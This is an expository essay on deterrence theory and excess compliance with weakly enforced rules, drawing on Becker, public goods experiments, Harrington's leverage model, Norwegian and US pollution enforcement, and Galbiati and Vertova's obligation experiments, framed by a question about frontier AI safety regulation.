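# Why compliance can exceed what expected fines justify, and whether this would hold for frontier AI safety rules

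## The expected penalty and the compliance it fails to explain

Deterrence theory holds that people and firms obey the law to avoid punishment. In its economic form, they compare the cost of following a rule with the fines a violation is likely to bring, and choose whichever is cheaper. Studies of taxpayers, polluting factories and volunteers in laboratory games have often reported more obedience than this comparison predicts, and economists, psychologists and legal scholars disagree about why. Legislators must now judge whether a safety rule would change the behavior of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, if the likely fine is small compared with the cost of obeying.

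### Becker's condition

The economic version goes back to a 1968 essay by the economist Gary Becker, who meant it to cover tax evasion and business offences as well as burglary. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of that essay, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds that of using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

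For a regulated firm the idea shrinks to one line. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of the literature on enforcement, took the case of a rule that demands a single indivisible step, such as installing a piece of equipment. Write c for the cost of that step, p for the probability that the regulator catches and fines a violator, and F for the fine. A self-interested firm will

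comply if c ≤ pF.

The product pF is the expected penalty. Suppose a factory must fit a filter costing $100,000, the fine for going without is $200,000, and one violator in ten pays it. The expected penalty is $20,000. An owner who leaves the filter out saves $100,000 for certain and loses $20,000 on average, so the condition predicts a violation. The regulator would have to raise the fine to $1 million or catch half of violators to reverse the prediction. Neither is easy. Inspections cost money, and Heyes lists several ceilings on fines: statutory maximums, political reluctance to impose severe but rare penalties, and a firm's inability to pay more than it owns.

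Multiplying p by F measures the deterrent exactly only for an owner who is indifferent to risk. Becker instead weighted the utility of each outcome by its probability. An owner who dislikes risk will find a one-in-ten chance of losing $200,000 worse than a certain loss of $20,000, and may therefore buy a filter that costs somewhat more than $20,000 purely from fear of the fine. For an owner who enjoys risk, p times F overstates the deterrent, and Becker interpreted the American data on serious crime as a sign that offenders, on balance, enjoyed risk.

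Compliance costs also differ between firms. Suppose ten factories need filters that would cost $10,000, $20,000 and so on up to $100,000. If the expected penalty is $20,000, the first two comply and the other eight do not. Simple deterrence therefore implies 20 percent compliance, so the fact that some firms obey a weakly enforced rule does not by itself need another explanation.

### Excess compliance, over-compliance and costless compliance

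If inspectors visited the ten factories and found six working filters, at least four would belong to firms whose cost of complying, c, exceeds the expected penalty, pF. Obeying when c is greater than pF is excess compliance. It concerns an actor's reasons for obeying, and identifying it requires knowing the costs as well as the compliance rate.

Over-compliance means doing more than the rule requires. In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Earnhart and Friesen (2014) studied the wastewater of 508 large American chemical plants between 1995 and 2001 and divided the amount each plant discharged by the amount its permit allowed. The ratio averaged 0.32, though it ran as high as 9.08. The plants therefore discharged on average about a third of what they were allowed, but the ratio shows neither what the cleaner water cost them nor what penalty they expected. Heyes gives a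 purely selfish reason for over-complying. If faulty measurement can get a firm fined even when it is within the limit, a firm that can abate cheaply will leave itself a margin. Conversely, a plant that spends heavily to sit exactly at its limit, with little fear of a fine, shows excess compliance without over-compliance.

Obeying a law adds no cost when the actor would have behaved that way anyway. If the filter recovers solvent that the factory can resell at a profit, the owner will fit it with or without a law, so c, the extra cost of obeying over what the actor would otherwise have done, is zero. *Why People Obey the Law* (Tyran and Feld, 2002) illustrates this with litter. Some people would carry their rubbish to a bin without any ordinance. Others would drop it if no law forbade them, but respect the law once it exists. A third group decides based on what everyone else does. Fines for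 littering are low, so all three groups may seem to comply more than deterrence can explain, but the first group's behaviour doesn't depend on the ordinance.

### The public goods game

Much of the evidence on excess compliance comes from laboratory experiments, where the experimenter sets c, p and F and so doesn't have to estimate them. These experiments usually use the public goods game. Each member of a group receives some money and decides, without seeing the others' choices, how much to keep and how much to pay into a common pot. The experimenter enlarges the pot and divides it equally among the members, regardless of who paid in.

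In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put players in groups of four and gave each player 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a shared pot. Each token in the pot paid every player 0.4 tokens. If all four keep their tokens, each ends with 20. If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 and each ends with 32. If one player keeps his 20 and the other three contribute theirs, he ends with 44 and they each end with 24. Whatever the others do, a player ends with 12 fewer tokens by contributing everything than by contributing nothing. Purely selfish players would therefore contribute nothing and end with 20 each, although they could have had 32.

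Real players behave differently. Fischbacher and colleagues asked 44 students how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the other three players, from 0 to 20. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. Thirteen would contribute nothing, whatever the others gave. Six matched the others up to about half the endowment, then gave less as the others gave more. Half, 22 students, gave more as the others gave more, though most gave a little less than the others' average. This is conditional cooperation, a willingness to contribute, or to obey, if one expects enough others to do the same. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and again found this to be the main pattern, with free riding frequent and unconditional generosity very rare. Li and Noussair (2025),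 in *Conditional cooperation and group size*, called it the most common behaviour in social dilemmas.

Conditional cooperation is fragile. Suppose a group has one player who never contributes and three who each match the average of what the others last contributed. If the three start at 10 tokens, each sees an average of 6.7 and contributes that in the next round, then 4.4, then 3.0. Fischbacher and colleagues tentatively proposed this mechanism, made faster by players' habit of contributing slightly less than the others, to explain why contributions fall in almost every repeated game. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) attribute the decline more to players learning how to earn more than to conditional cooperation. Their study of 616 participants separated information about what others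 had contributed from information about one's own earnings.

Their objection is part of a wider dispute about whether players understand the game. Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated that at most 4 percent misunderstood it. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that in one of the two studies behind that figure, 74 percent of players got a different comprehension question wrong, and that contributions showed the same rising pattern when the other group members were computers, which nobody has a reason to treat fairly. However, *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* reports an experiment that told some players which choices maximise their own income and which maximise the group's, and found no statistically significant change in what they contributed. The dispute remains open. It weakens claims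 about how much people contribute more than it weakens comparisons between a game with a rule and the same game without one, since confused players should turn up in both. Even those comparisons are not entirely safe, because the amount of confusion varies with how the experimenter describes the game, as Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) point out in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*.

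### Mild law and severe law

Tyran and Feld turned the game into a model of law by adding an obligation and a sanction. Their groups had three members with 20 points each, and each point put in the pot gave every member 0.5 points. The law required each member to contribute all 20. Anyone who contributed less was certain to lose a fixed number of points.

A player who obeys this law gives up 20 points and gets 10 back from the pot, so c is 10. The sanction is certain, so p is 1 and the expected penalty equals the sanction. Tyran and Feld set the sanction at 4 points in one version and 14 in another. A selfish player would break the law with the 4-point sanction and obey the one with the 14-point sanction. Such a player wouldn't obey partially, since contributing 19 points means giving up nearly as much as contributing 20 and still paying the sanction. A law is mild if its sanction is too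 small to make obedience worthwhile for a purely self-interested actor, and severe if its sanction is large enough. *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent* (Tyran and Feld, 2006), the published version of the study, uses the terms in the same sense.

Whether a fine is mild depends on how the expected fine compares with the cost of complying, so the size of the fine alone can be misleading. The $200,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of being imposed amounts to an expected fine of $20,000, which is severe for a factory that can comply for $15,000 but mild for a neighbour that would need $100,000. A fine of many millions is also mild if complying costs a company more than the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it.

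### The extended condition

When an actor obeys a mild law, something other than the expected penalty must fill the gap. The candidates fall under two headings, and adding them to Becker's condition gives

comply if c ≤ pF + N + qL.

N is the value the actor places on obeying, expressed in money. L is the reputational loss, meaning the money a violator loses through the reactions of customers, investors, staff or the public, apart from fines and damages. q is the chance that the public learns of the violation. For the factory owner to install the filter, N + qL must be at least $80,000. If the owner sees a one-in-five chance that the local paper will find out, and expects to lose $250,000 in orders if it does, then qL is $50,000 and N must be at least $30,000. If the owner places no value on obeying the law, L must be at least $400,000 at the same chance of discovery.

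This is consistent with Becker, who counted "psychic" as well as monetary income from an offence and listed a rise in law-abidingness, perhaps because of education, among the things that reduce crime. The extended condition separates two items that matter for policy from his catch-all variable. The closest published model is Earnhart and Friesen's, in which a manager values both profit and the "warm glow" of complying. If the manager is risk-neutral and the glow is measured in money, their condition for compliance reduces to c ≤ pF + N.

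The terms on the right may not be independent. Earnhart and Friesen assume that the warm glow fades as enforcement grows. This is an instance of crowding out, a fall in voluntary effort caused by a penalty, payment or requirement. If the factory's fine rises to $300,000, the expected penalty goes up by $10,000, but if the owner's N falls by more than that, the higher fine reduces compliance. For a conditional cooperator, N also rises with the number of others who seem likely to obey. If the public hears of violations only through the regulator's announcements, q cannot exceed p, so more inspections raise both the expected penalty and the reputational threat.

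### What one would have to measure

The extended condition can be made to fit any firm that complies, because nobody observes N directly and one can always pick a value large enough to close the gap. If the only evidence that the factory's N was $80,000 is that the factory complied, that figure does not explain why it complied.

So the other terms need to be measured independently first, starting with the cost. If the regulator's figure of $100,000 is wrong and the filter costs $15,000, there is no excess compliance to explain. Managers' beliefs about p and F also need to be measured, because managers act on those beliefs. A manager who thinks inspectors catch half of violators expects a penalty of $100,000 and complies out of prudence. Tyran and Feld gave this as a reason for running a laboratory experiment, since in ordinary life people may overestimate the legal sanction or expect informal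 punishment on top of it.

Some of the reported compliance may not be real, which is one reason for caution about the claim that polluters obey despite low fines. Heyes warns that regulators classify a polluter as compliant unless they have shown otherwise. He cites a 1979 estimate by the General Accounting Office, the audit office of the US Congress, that only 3 percent of the sources officially in full compliance with air pollution limits really were. The compliance rate also depends on whether it measures the share of sources that violate the rules or the share of time they spend in violation. An early White House study that Heyes quotes found 65 percent of industrial sources in violation, but for only 11 percent of the time.

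Separating N from qL requires removing the audience, holding the expected penalty fixed, and comparing behaviour with and without the rule. Tyran and Feld's players decided anonymously and met only once, so neither shaming nor reputation could influence them. The version without a law is essential because players contributed 30 percent of their points even when there was no law. A contribution of 30 percent under a mild law would therefore be no sign that the law had any effect.

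Researchers can isolate qL by changing only the publicity while keeping the rule and the fine the same, for instance by publishing some violations and withholding others. They then measure how firms behave and how much exposed violators lose in sales or share price. To get L, they have to subtract the fine and any damages from that loss, or the same dollars enter the condition twice. If firms change their conduct but exposed violators lose nothing, the managers either feared a loss that did not occur or acted out of shame, which belongs to N.

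## How much of the excess is deterrence left out of the calculation

A firm that seems to comply more than expected fines justify may be responding to risks that the estimate of pF missed. The simplest estimate multiplies the chance of an inspection this year (p) by the typical fine (F). But a violator may also face closer inspection next year, an order to install the filter anyway, prosecution if it ignores a warning, or a report from someone else who knows about the violation. These are all ordinary deterrence, and counting them leaves less compliance for duty or reputation to explain.

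### The Harrington paradox and its thin evidence

The economist Winston Harrington gave the best-known statement of the gap in 1988. He observed that American pollution regulators rarely checked most polluters, and that most states seldom imposed a penalty even when they found a violation, yet polluters seemed to comply much of the time. Heyes and Rickman, in *Regulatory dealing* (1999), called this the Harrington paradox, and it prompted a long series of theoretical papers.

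Nyborg and Telle (2004), in *A dissolving paradox*, looked for the evidence behind the third observation and found little. Harrington relied on American studies from the late 1970s and early 1980s, mainly a 1986 book he co-wrote, which itself contains evidence of widespread violations. Later theorists cited the book, Harrington's article, or a 1992 survey that only cites the article. Two other accounts of lax enforcement in the United States reported violation rates often far above 50 percent. Some Canadian figures show higher compliance. Between 1986 and 1989, six of nine industrial sectors met all their monthly standards more than 70 percent of the time, even though regulators levied few fines. But those figures don't distinguish trivial breaches from serious ones.

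Nyborg and Telle add that reliable data on firms' compliance costs are generally hard to get, and any finding of excess compliance needs such data. When they published the study two years later, as *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (2006), they called the paradox a hypothesis rather than an established fact.

### How closer inspection multiplies a small fine

Harrington explained the paradox without appealing to duty or shame. In his model, the regulator sorts firms into an ordinary group, which it inspects rarely and punishes lightly, and a watched group, which it inspects often and punishes more heavily. An ordinary firm caught violating moves to the watched group, and a watched firm that passes an inspection has some chance of moving back.

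Suppose complying costs a firm 10 per period and the law caps the fine at 8. In the ordinary group, the regulator catches a violator with probability 0.2 and moves it to the watched group without a fine. In the watched group, the regulator inspects every period, fines every violator 8, and returns a complier to the ordinary group with probability 0.5. The firm weighs a cost next period at 0.9 of the same cost today. A one-period calculation predicts no compliance, because even a certain fine of 8 is cheaper than complying.

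A firm that looks ahead has to compare whole policies. Take the policy of violating in the ordinary group and complying in the watched one. Write V₁ for the present value of all the firm's future costs if it is now in the ordinary group, and V₂ for the same total if it is now in the watched group. Then

V₁ = 0 + 0.9 × (0.8 V₁ + 0.2 V₂)

V₂ = 10 + 0.9 × (0.5 V₁ + 0.5 V₂).

In each line, the first number is the cost this period, and the bracket averages over the states the firm could be in next period. The V₁ equation simplifies to V₁ = 0.643 V₂. Substituting that into the V₂ equation gives V₂ = 38.36 and V₁ = 24.66. We can calculate the costs of the other three policies the same way.

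| Policy | Total cost, starting in the ordinary group | Total cost, starting in the watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Violate in ordinary, comply in watched | 24.66 | 38.36 |
| Never comply | 51.43 | 80.00 |
| Always comply | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Comply in ordinary, violate in watched | 100.00 | 80.00 |

The mixed policy is cheapest from either starting point. A firm in the watched group pays 10 to comply but gets a 50% chance of leaving the group. Leaving reduces its future costs by 13.70, so the chance is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 13.70, or 6.16 today. The net cost of complying is therefore 3.84, less than the fine of 8.

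Over a long period, the firm spends two periods in seven, about 29 percent, under watch and complying. It must enter the watched group as often as it leaves, and it enters after 20 percent of its ordinary periods and leaves after 50 percent of its watched ones. It never pays a fine, so anyone who estimated the expected penalty from fines collected would put it at zero and conclude that the firm obeyed out of principle.

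Economists call this effect leverage. With these numbers, a fine of 8 induces a firm in the watched group to comply as long as compliance costs no more than about 20.9. But the firm still violates 71 percent of the time, so the example explains some compliance where the simple condition predicts none, but not a high rate. If the regulator released only 8 percent of compliers from the watched group each period, the firm would comply about 71 percent of the time, but the regulator would be inspecting it in 77 percent of periods instead of 43 percent. At 7 percent, the chance of release would be too small to justify the cost of complying, and the firm would stop complying altogether.

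Leverage also doesn't make firms in the ordinary group comply, even when compliance costs them little. In this example, a violation found in that group carries no fine, so even a firm that could comply for 1 would violate until the regulator moved it out of the group. Harrington's general model allows a fine in the ordinary group, and firms whose compliance costs are below the expected fine always comply.

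The model also makes strong assumptions about information. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, argued that Harrington's results depend heavily on all firms being identical and on the regulator knowing their costs, and need not hold otherwise. Inspectors' mistakes also matter. An earlier model by Joseph Greenberg added a third group for habitual offenders that firms can never leave. This can cut violations dramatically, but if inspectors sometimes fail an innocent firm, every firm eventually ends up in that group.

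Regulators seem to behave somewhat as Harrington assumed. Eric Helland found that American pulp and paper mills caught in violation faced more frequent inspections for one or two quarters. Heyes and Rickman proposed instead that the agency tolerates violations in some contexts to obtain more compliance in others. Both explanations require the regulator and the firm to keep dealing with each other, as a regulator and a few AI developers would.

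### Harrington's rules in the laboratory

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested these rules on 114 undergraduates at Purdue University. Each student chose between complying and violating 61 times, over seven sequences of rounds. After each round, the sequence had a 90 percent chance of continuing, which represents the discount factor of 0.9. Students in the ordinary group faced a 20 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars. In the watched group, the chance was 50 percent and the fine was 300, for an expected penalty of 150. The experimenters varied the cost of complying and the chance that a student who was inspected and found complying would leave the watched group.

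The table gives compliance in the watched group.

| Cost of complying | Chance of release after passing an inspection | One-period prediction | Harrington's prediction | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| 100 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| 200 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 51% |
| 200 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 63% |
| 375 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| 375 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 36% |

The rows with a cost of 200 test leverage, because complying costs more than the expected penalty, yet a student with a good chance of release should still comply. Compliance was 12 percentage points higher when release was likely, which is statistically significant but far below the 100 points the model predicts. About half of the students complied even when release was unlikely and violating paid better.

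Cason and Gangadharan attribute the excess compliance to mistakes. In their statistical model, players choose the more profitable option more often than the less profitable one, and make fewer errors when errors would lose them more money. With a single error parameter fitted to all the main treatments, the model predicted every violation rate to within 14 percentage points. Students also made fewer errors in the later sequences. When the model allowed for risk aversion, the best estimate was zero. The experimenters also found no group of consistently honest players, since every student violated at least a third of the time.

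The word "violate" in the instructions probably doesn't explain the surplus either. A similar experiment by Clark, Friesen and Muller called the choices "Option A" and "Option B" and found 75 percent compliance in the watched group, compared with 63 percent here, though the two designs also differed in other ways.

Excess compliance can therefore occur among people who are trying to make money but sometimes misjudge how to do it. The error model also suggests a problem for regulators who use Harrington's cheapest scheme. The scheme leaves firms with only a slight preference for complying, so a firm prone to error would comply about half the time.

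### Norway's second chances

Norwegian records at first seem to show Harrington's paradox. Nyborg and Telle used the Norwegian Pollution Control Authority's 1992–2002 inspection records for 794 firms with emission permits, and annual self-reports from 304 firms up to 2000. The authority inspected self-reporting firms every 27 months on average, and even the most hazardous ones only every 15 months. Its officers considered prosecution after about 3 percent of inspections, and it filed 34 formal accusations between 1998 and 2001, yet serious, lasting violations were rare.

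However, most firms were not complying. From 1997 onwards, inspectors found at least one permit breach in 79 percent of inspections, and over those six years they found one at 93 percent of the firms they visited. They classed breaches as major in 12 percent of inspections. Even the firms' own reports indicated violations in 57 percent of cases.

The enforcement procedure fits this pattern. When inspectors find a breach, the authority normally sends a warning letter with a deadline, and it takes no further action if the firm documents that it has fixed the problem. A firm that ignores the warning risks daily fines, the loss of its permit or a referral to the police. Almost every firm the authority formally accused received a criminal penalty. One plant paid more than half a million euros for releasing mercury into a fjord, and the maximum sentence for individuals is 15 years in prison. A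 violator therefore faces a penalty close to zero before the warning and a large one after it. Averaging the two gives a low pF that describes neither situation.

Inspections themselves also deter violations, because firms pay up to about 25,000 euros for each one and a bad result brings the next one forward by roughly 240 days. Even infrequent visits can catch a lot, since inspectors look mainly at equipment, maintenance and internal routines, which a manager cannot easily fix on the morning of a visit.

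When an inspection led officers to recommend extra visits or consider prosecution, 76 percent of the firms received a clean or routine recommendation at the next one. Nyborg and Telle read this as firms responding to a credible threat. The same improvement would occur if some serious breaches were accidents, because a firm usually does better after an unlucky year. Their findings leave much less compliance unexplained than the headline figures suggest, but because their data don't include compliance costs, Nyborg and Telle cannot show that deterrence accounts for all the compliance.

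### When violating pays even after the fine

The condition c ≤ pF also leaves out court orders. The factory owner in the earlier example saves $100,000 by not installing the filter. If a court makes convicted violators install it as well as pay the $200,000 fine, the one owner in ten whom the regulator catches saves nothing. The average saving falls to $90,000, and the net gain from violating, after subtracting the $20,000 expected fine, falls from $80,000 to $70,000. If detection is certain, the owner gains only the use of the money until the court orders the installation.

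Atkinson (2023), in *Profiting from Pollution*, measured how much firms gain from such delays. He studied 845 civil court cases that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) brought under the Clean Air Act against power plants, refineries and other fixed sources of pollution. For each case, he repeated the calculation that the agency's software makes. For example, a plant that should have installed equipment in 2000 might have spent $1 million on it in 2010. Construction was cheaper in 2000, so complying on time would have cost about $708,000. To have $1 million in 2010, the firm needed to invest only about $426,000 in 2000 at the average return on capital. It therefore gained about $282,000 in 2000 dollars. By 2010 that gain had grown to roughly $662,000, so any smaller penalty would leave the firm better off than if it had complied on time.

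By this measure, 36 percent of the violations were profitable after penalties. Firms gained $4.15 billion in total and paid $961 million, so penalties would have had to be 4.3 times as large to cancel the gain. The shortfall was concentrated in cases with high compliance costs. Among the quarter with compliance costs above $10 million, the median gain was 6.3 times the penalty. Small violators usually lost money, because the agency adds a charge for the gravity of an offence, which does not grow with the sum at stake.

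In one case, the copper company ASARCO agreed in 2015 to spend about $150 million on bringing an Arizona smelter into compliance. It also paid a $4.5 million penalty and $9 million for local projects such as paving a road. Atkinson estimates that ASARCO gained $32.6 million from the delay, or $19.1 million after subtracting the penalty and the project money. The true gain is probably higher, because he counted the delay in every case only from the date when the agency referred it to the Department of Justice, and ASARCO had been in violation for six years by then.

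These estimates assume that violations are detected. A firm deciding in advance whether to comply would also count the chance of never being caught, which makes violating more attractive still. But Atkinson may overstate the gain from violating, because he counts fines and supplementary projects but not lawyers' fees, and assumes that polluters suffer no meaningful reputational loss. A more serious problem is that his sample contains only violators. Deterrence theory predicts that firms will violate where it pays, so profitable violations are consistent with it. A large plant that faced the same costs and complied on time would be evidence against the theory, but such plants never appear in court records.

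Fines were low even though the law allowed higher ones. The Clean Air Act allows up to $101,439 per violation per day, or about $37 million a year, while the largest package of penalties and projects in any of these cases was $24 million. Atkinson thinks the most likely reason is that officials with limited resources prefer to settle quickly and get the pollution stopped. An analyst who uses the statutory maximum in the condition will therefore classify the law as severe, even though the penalties for large polluters have been mild in practice.

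### What one fine does to other plants

A fine may also deter firms that did not pay it. Shimshack and Ward (2007), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, followed 251 large American pulp and paper mills in 28 states for 168 months between 1990 and 2004. They tracked discharges of suspended solids and of organic matter that uses up oxygen in the water. On average, the mills discharged less than 40 percent of the organic matter and about 30 percent of the solids they were permitted. In a typical month about 1 percent of mills were in violation.

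State regulators imposed only 39 fines for these pollutants, averaging about $32,700. There were some 590 months in which a mill exceeded a limit, so regulators imposed about one fine for every fifteen violating months. That works out to an expected fine of roughly $2,100 per violating month, which on its own gave the mills little reason to comply.

Yet the mills reacted to fines on other mills in the same state. Shimshack and Ward compared each mill's discharges in the year after such a fine with its discharges at other times, allowing for seasons, inspections and long-run trends. Discharges of organic matter fell by about 6 percent and of solids by about 8 percent. When the researchers randomly reshuffled the fines among mills, the effect disappeared, so coincidental timing is an unlikely explanation.

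Even mills well below their limits had reason to fear a fine, and they cut back as well. Discharges vary with the weather and with the bacteria that treat the waste, so a mill that is well under its limit in most months can still break the law in a bad one. About half of all violations for organic matter came from mills whose median discharge was less than half the limit. The mills most at risk from swings in organic matter cut back most after a fine. They also reduced solids, probably because the same treatment removes both.

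The expected penalty, then, depends on news about the regulator as well as on the average rate of fining. This does not explain why the mills' average discharges were persistently so low, and Shimshack and Ward say they do not try to explain it. Their estimate of the effect of one additional recent fine cannot show what the mills would do if fines disappeared.

### Third-party reports and mistaken beliefs

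Income tax seems even more puzzling, since authorities audit few returns and yet most people pay. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011) reports an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and none of the rest, and the following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen members of both halves. Evasion was close to zero on income reported by employers, banks and other third parties, but substantial on income that taxpayers reported themselves. The earlier audits and the letters raised self-reported income but had no effect on income that third parties reported.

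For wages, the audit rate understates p. If an employee understates a salary that the employer has already reported, the tax authority can notice the mismatch without an audit. Most Danish income is reported this way, so overall evasion was modest even though people evaded readily where they could. A low audit rate combined with high tax compliance is therefore poor evidence that people pay out of duty.

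Managers and taxpayers may also comply because they overestimate the risk of being penalised. Shimshack and Ward did not measure beliefs directly. The reaction to a neighbour's fine shows that beliefs about the risk change, but not whether they are too high. Experience should correct some errors, as it did for the students in Cason and Gangadharan's study. But a firm that always complies never learns what would have happened if it had not, so the firms that most overestimate the risk are the least likely to discover their mistake.

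### How much of the puzzle survives

These studies can't be used to calculate what percentage of the excess is omitted deterrence, because none measured compliance costs, believed penalties and conduct for the same firms. For income reported by third parties, omitted deterrence explains almost all of the excess. In Norway, violators were numerous where the threat was weak and scarcer where it was strong, which leaves only a small, unmeasured part of the excess unexplained. The American mills' low average discharges are still unexplained, but they are excess compliance only if the extra treatment cost more than the penalties it avoided.

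The strongest candidates for real excess compliance are large plants that met the Clean Air Act on time although delay would have saved them money. The deterrence left out of the calculation does not fully explain their compliance, since violating was often profitable even for firms that the agency caught. The number of such plants is unknown.

The laboratory evidence does not settle the matter either. Cason and Gangadharan's students complied more than the full calculation justified, and mistakes account for most of the excess. But their violations harmed nobody, so they had little reason to comply out of obligation to others. Tyran and Feld's game did give players such a reason. Its players met only once and the sanction was certain, so neither future inspections nor an exaggerated fear of detection could explain any increase in contributions under a mild law.

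## What a mandated contribution does apart from its penalty

Tyran and Feld's mild law combined a demand to contribute with a small sanction. If people give more under such a law, the cause could be the demand, the sanction or both. Galbiati and Vertova (2007), in *Behavioural Effects of Obligations*, isolated the demand, which they call the obligation, by holding the incentives fixed and changing only the minimum contribution that the instructions required.

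### Changing the requirement and nothing else

In their experiment, 108 students at the University of Siena played one round of a public goods game in anonymous groups of six. Each player had 20 tokens to keep or put in a common pot, and each token in the pot paid every group member 0.3 tokens. Each player then had a 1-in-12 chance of being audited. An audited player lost 1.2 tokens for each token their contribution fell short of the required minimum, or gained 1.2 for each token above it.

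A player who contributes one more token therefore gets back 0.3 from the pot and, on average, 0.1 from the audit (1.2 divided by 12). The net cost is 0.6, so a selfish player contributes nothing, whatever the minimum. Real laws seldom reward people for exceeding a minimum, but the design needs the reward to keep the net cost the same at every minimum. With a penalty alone, each token above the minimum would cost 0.7, so raising the minimum from 4 to 16 would reduce the cost of the fifth to sixteenth tokens from 0.7 to 0.6.

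Galbiati and Vertova assigned 36 students to each of three groups, which had no minimum contribution, a minimum of 4 tokens or a minimum of 16. Everyone could still contribute anything from 0 to 20. The minimum of 16 was a mild law because the expected fine, pF, was smaller than the cost of complying, c. Contributing 16 tokens rather than nothing returned 4.8 from the pot, so c was 11.2. Contributing nothing carried a 1-in-12 chance of losing 19.2 tokens, so pF was only 1.6.

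| Required minimum | Average contribution | Average guess about what others gave | Average conditional contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.30 | 9.44 | 7.81 |
| 4 | 9.36 | 8.69 | 10.31 |
| 16 | 15.05 | 14.67 | 12.62 |

Students contributed far more when the minimum was 16, and many chose amounts close to 16 or slightly above. The small difference between a minimum of 4 and no minimum could easily be due to chance. A minimum of 4 was less than the average student gave anyway.

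The sums were small. Students with a required minimum of 16 tokens gave 6.75 more on average than students with no minimum, at a net cost of about 4 tokens each. At three tokens to the euro, the requirement led the average student to give up about €1.35.

### Expectations or duty

A stated minimum could raise contributions by changing what people expect each other to give. A conditional cooperator who thinks the rest of the group will give 16 has a reason to give more too. The minimum could also change how much people feel they ought to give, whatever the others do. Both effects belong to N in the extended condition, but the effect of expectations should disappear once people see others breaking the rule, while a sense of duty might survive.

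To tell them apart, Galbiati and Vertova borrowed Fischbacher and colleagues' method. After the first decision, each student filled in a table showing how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others in their group, from 0 to 20. For one randomly chosen member of each group, the table determined the actual contribution, so careless answers could cost money. The students then guessed the others' actual average contribution and earned 3 tokens if they were correct.

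Guesses about what others would give rose from 9.44 tokens with no minimum to 14.67 with a minimum of 16, so expectations probably account for part of the effect. But conditional contributions also rose, from 7.81 to 12.62. Because the table fixes what the others give, expectations cannot explain this 4.81-token increase. If the increase were the same at every level of giving by others, it would account for about 70 percent of the 6.75-token rise in actual contributions.

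That split is only rough, since the averages give equal weight to all 21 hypothetical cases, including improbable ones. With a minimum of 4, for example, conditional contributions were significantly higher than with no minimum, yet actual contributions hardly changed. The difference in conditional contributions was largest where the others gave a lot, and students with this minimum expected the others to give only about 9 tokens. The students' guesses may also be unreliable, because they made them after choosing their own contributions, and people who have just given 16 tokens may assume that others did the same.

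A 2013 experiment by Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch provides more evidence for duty (summarised in Keser, Markstädter and Schmidt, 2014, *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision*). Players were paired, and in some pairs the two had different required minimums. They responded to their own minimum but not to their partner's. If requirements worked only through expectations about what others would contribute, a higher minimum for the partner should also have raised a player's contribution.

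### How much one round can establish

Galbiati and Vertova ran only one session for each minimum, so anything unusual about a session would look like an effect of the requirement. By the usual statistical test, 17 of the 36 students with no minimum were conditional cooperators, compared with 29 of those with a minimum of 4 and 23 of those with a minimum of 16. The requirement may have turned some students into conditional cooperators, or the sessions may have happened to attract different people. Among conditional cooperators alone, conditional contributions still rose with the minimum, but the difference between minimums of 0 and 4 was no longer significant at the 5 percent level.

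The effect of the high minimum is harder to attribute to which students took part. Galbiati and Vertova note that players in one-shot games with no obligation usually give 40 to 50 percent of their money. The students with no minimum gave a typical 42 percent, while those with a minimum of 16 gave 75 percent. The statistical tests are also conservative, because they count each group of six as a single observation even though no student knew what the others had chosen.

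The design also doesn't control for how the incentives felt. An audit could only bring a reward when there was no minimum, but it mostly threatened a loss when the minimum was 16. Many people dislike losing money more than they like gaining it, so the same 0.1 tokens may have felt like a stronger incentive with the minimum. Even if losses counted double, giving a token would still cost 0.5 tokens, so a selfish student would still give nothing. But the stronger incentive might have swayed students who were already inclined to give.

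A test with no audit removes this problem. Galbiati and Vertova (2014), in *How laws affect behavior*, report that requested minimum contributions had a sizeable effect even without a penalty or reward. When they added incentives too weak to make contributing pay, the combination supported high contributions. Keser and colleagues describe the same results more cautiously, saying that high obligations alone raised contributions moderately and weak incentives alone did not raise them significantly. Romaniuc, in *What Makes Law to Change Behavior*, likewise treats the obligation and the small incentive as separate mechanisms. On this evidence, a weak penalty reinforced the requirement instead of crowding out willingness to contribute.

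### Repetition and visible violations

Most rules apply for years, so people learn whether others obey them. Galbiati and Vertova (2006), in *Obligations and cooperative behaviour in public good games*, had players repeat the game. Average contributions again varied with the minimum, and higher minimums slowed but did not stop the usual decline from round to round. When the experimenters unexpectedly raised the minimum, contributions recovered for a while before falling again. Lowering it did not change the decline. In Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch's repeated game, players with an obligation also contributed more in the early rounds, but by the end their contributions were statistically indistinguishable from those of players without one.

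The 2014 experiments seem more encouraging, since Galbiati and Vertova found that obligations backed by weak incentives "strongly sustain cooperation". The results may differ from the earlier ones because this study included a high probability of audit as well as a low one. Even then, the obligation needed some support from incentives to last.

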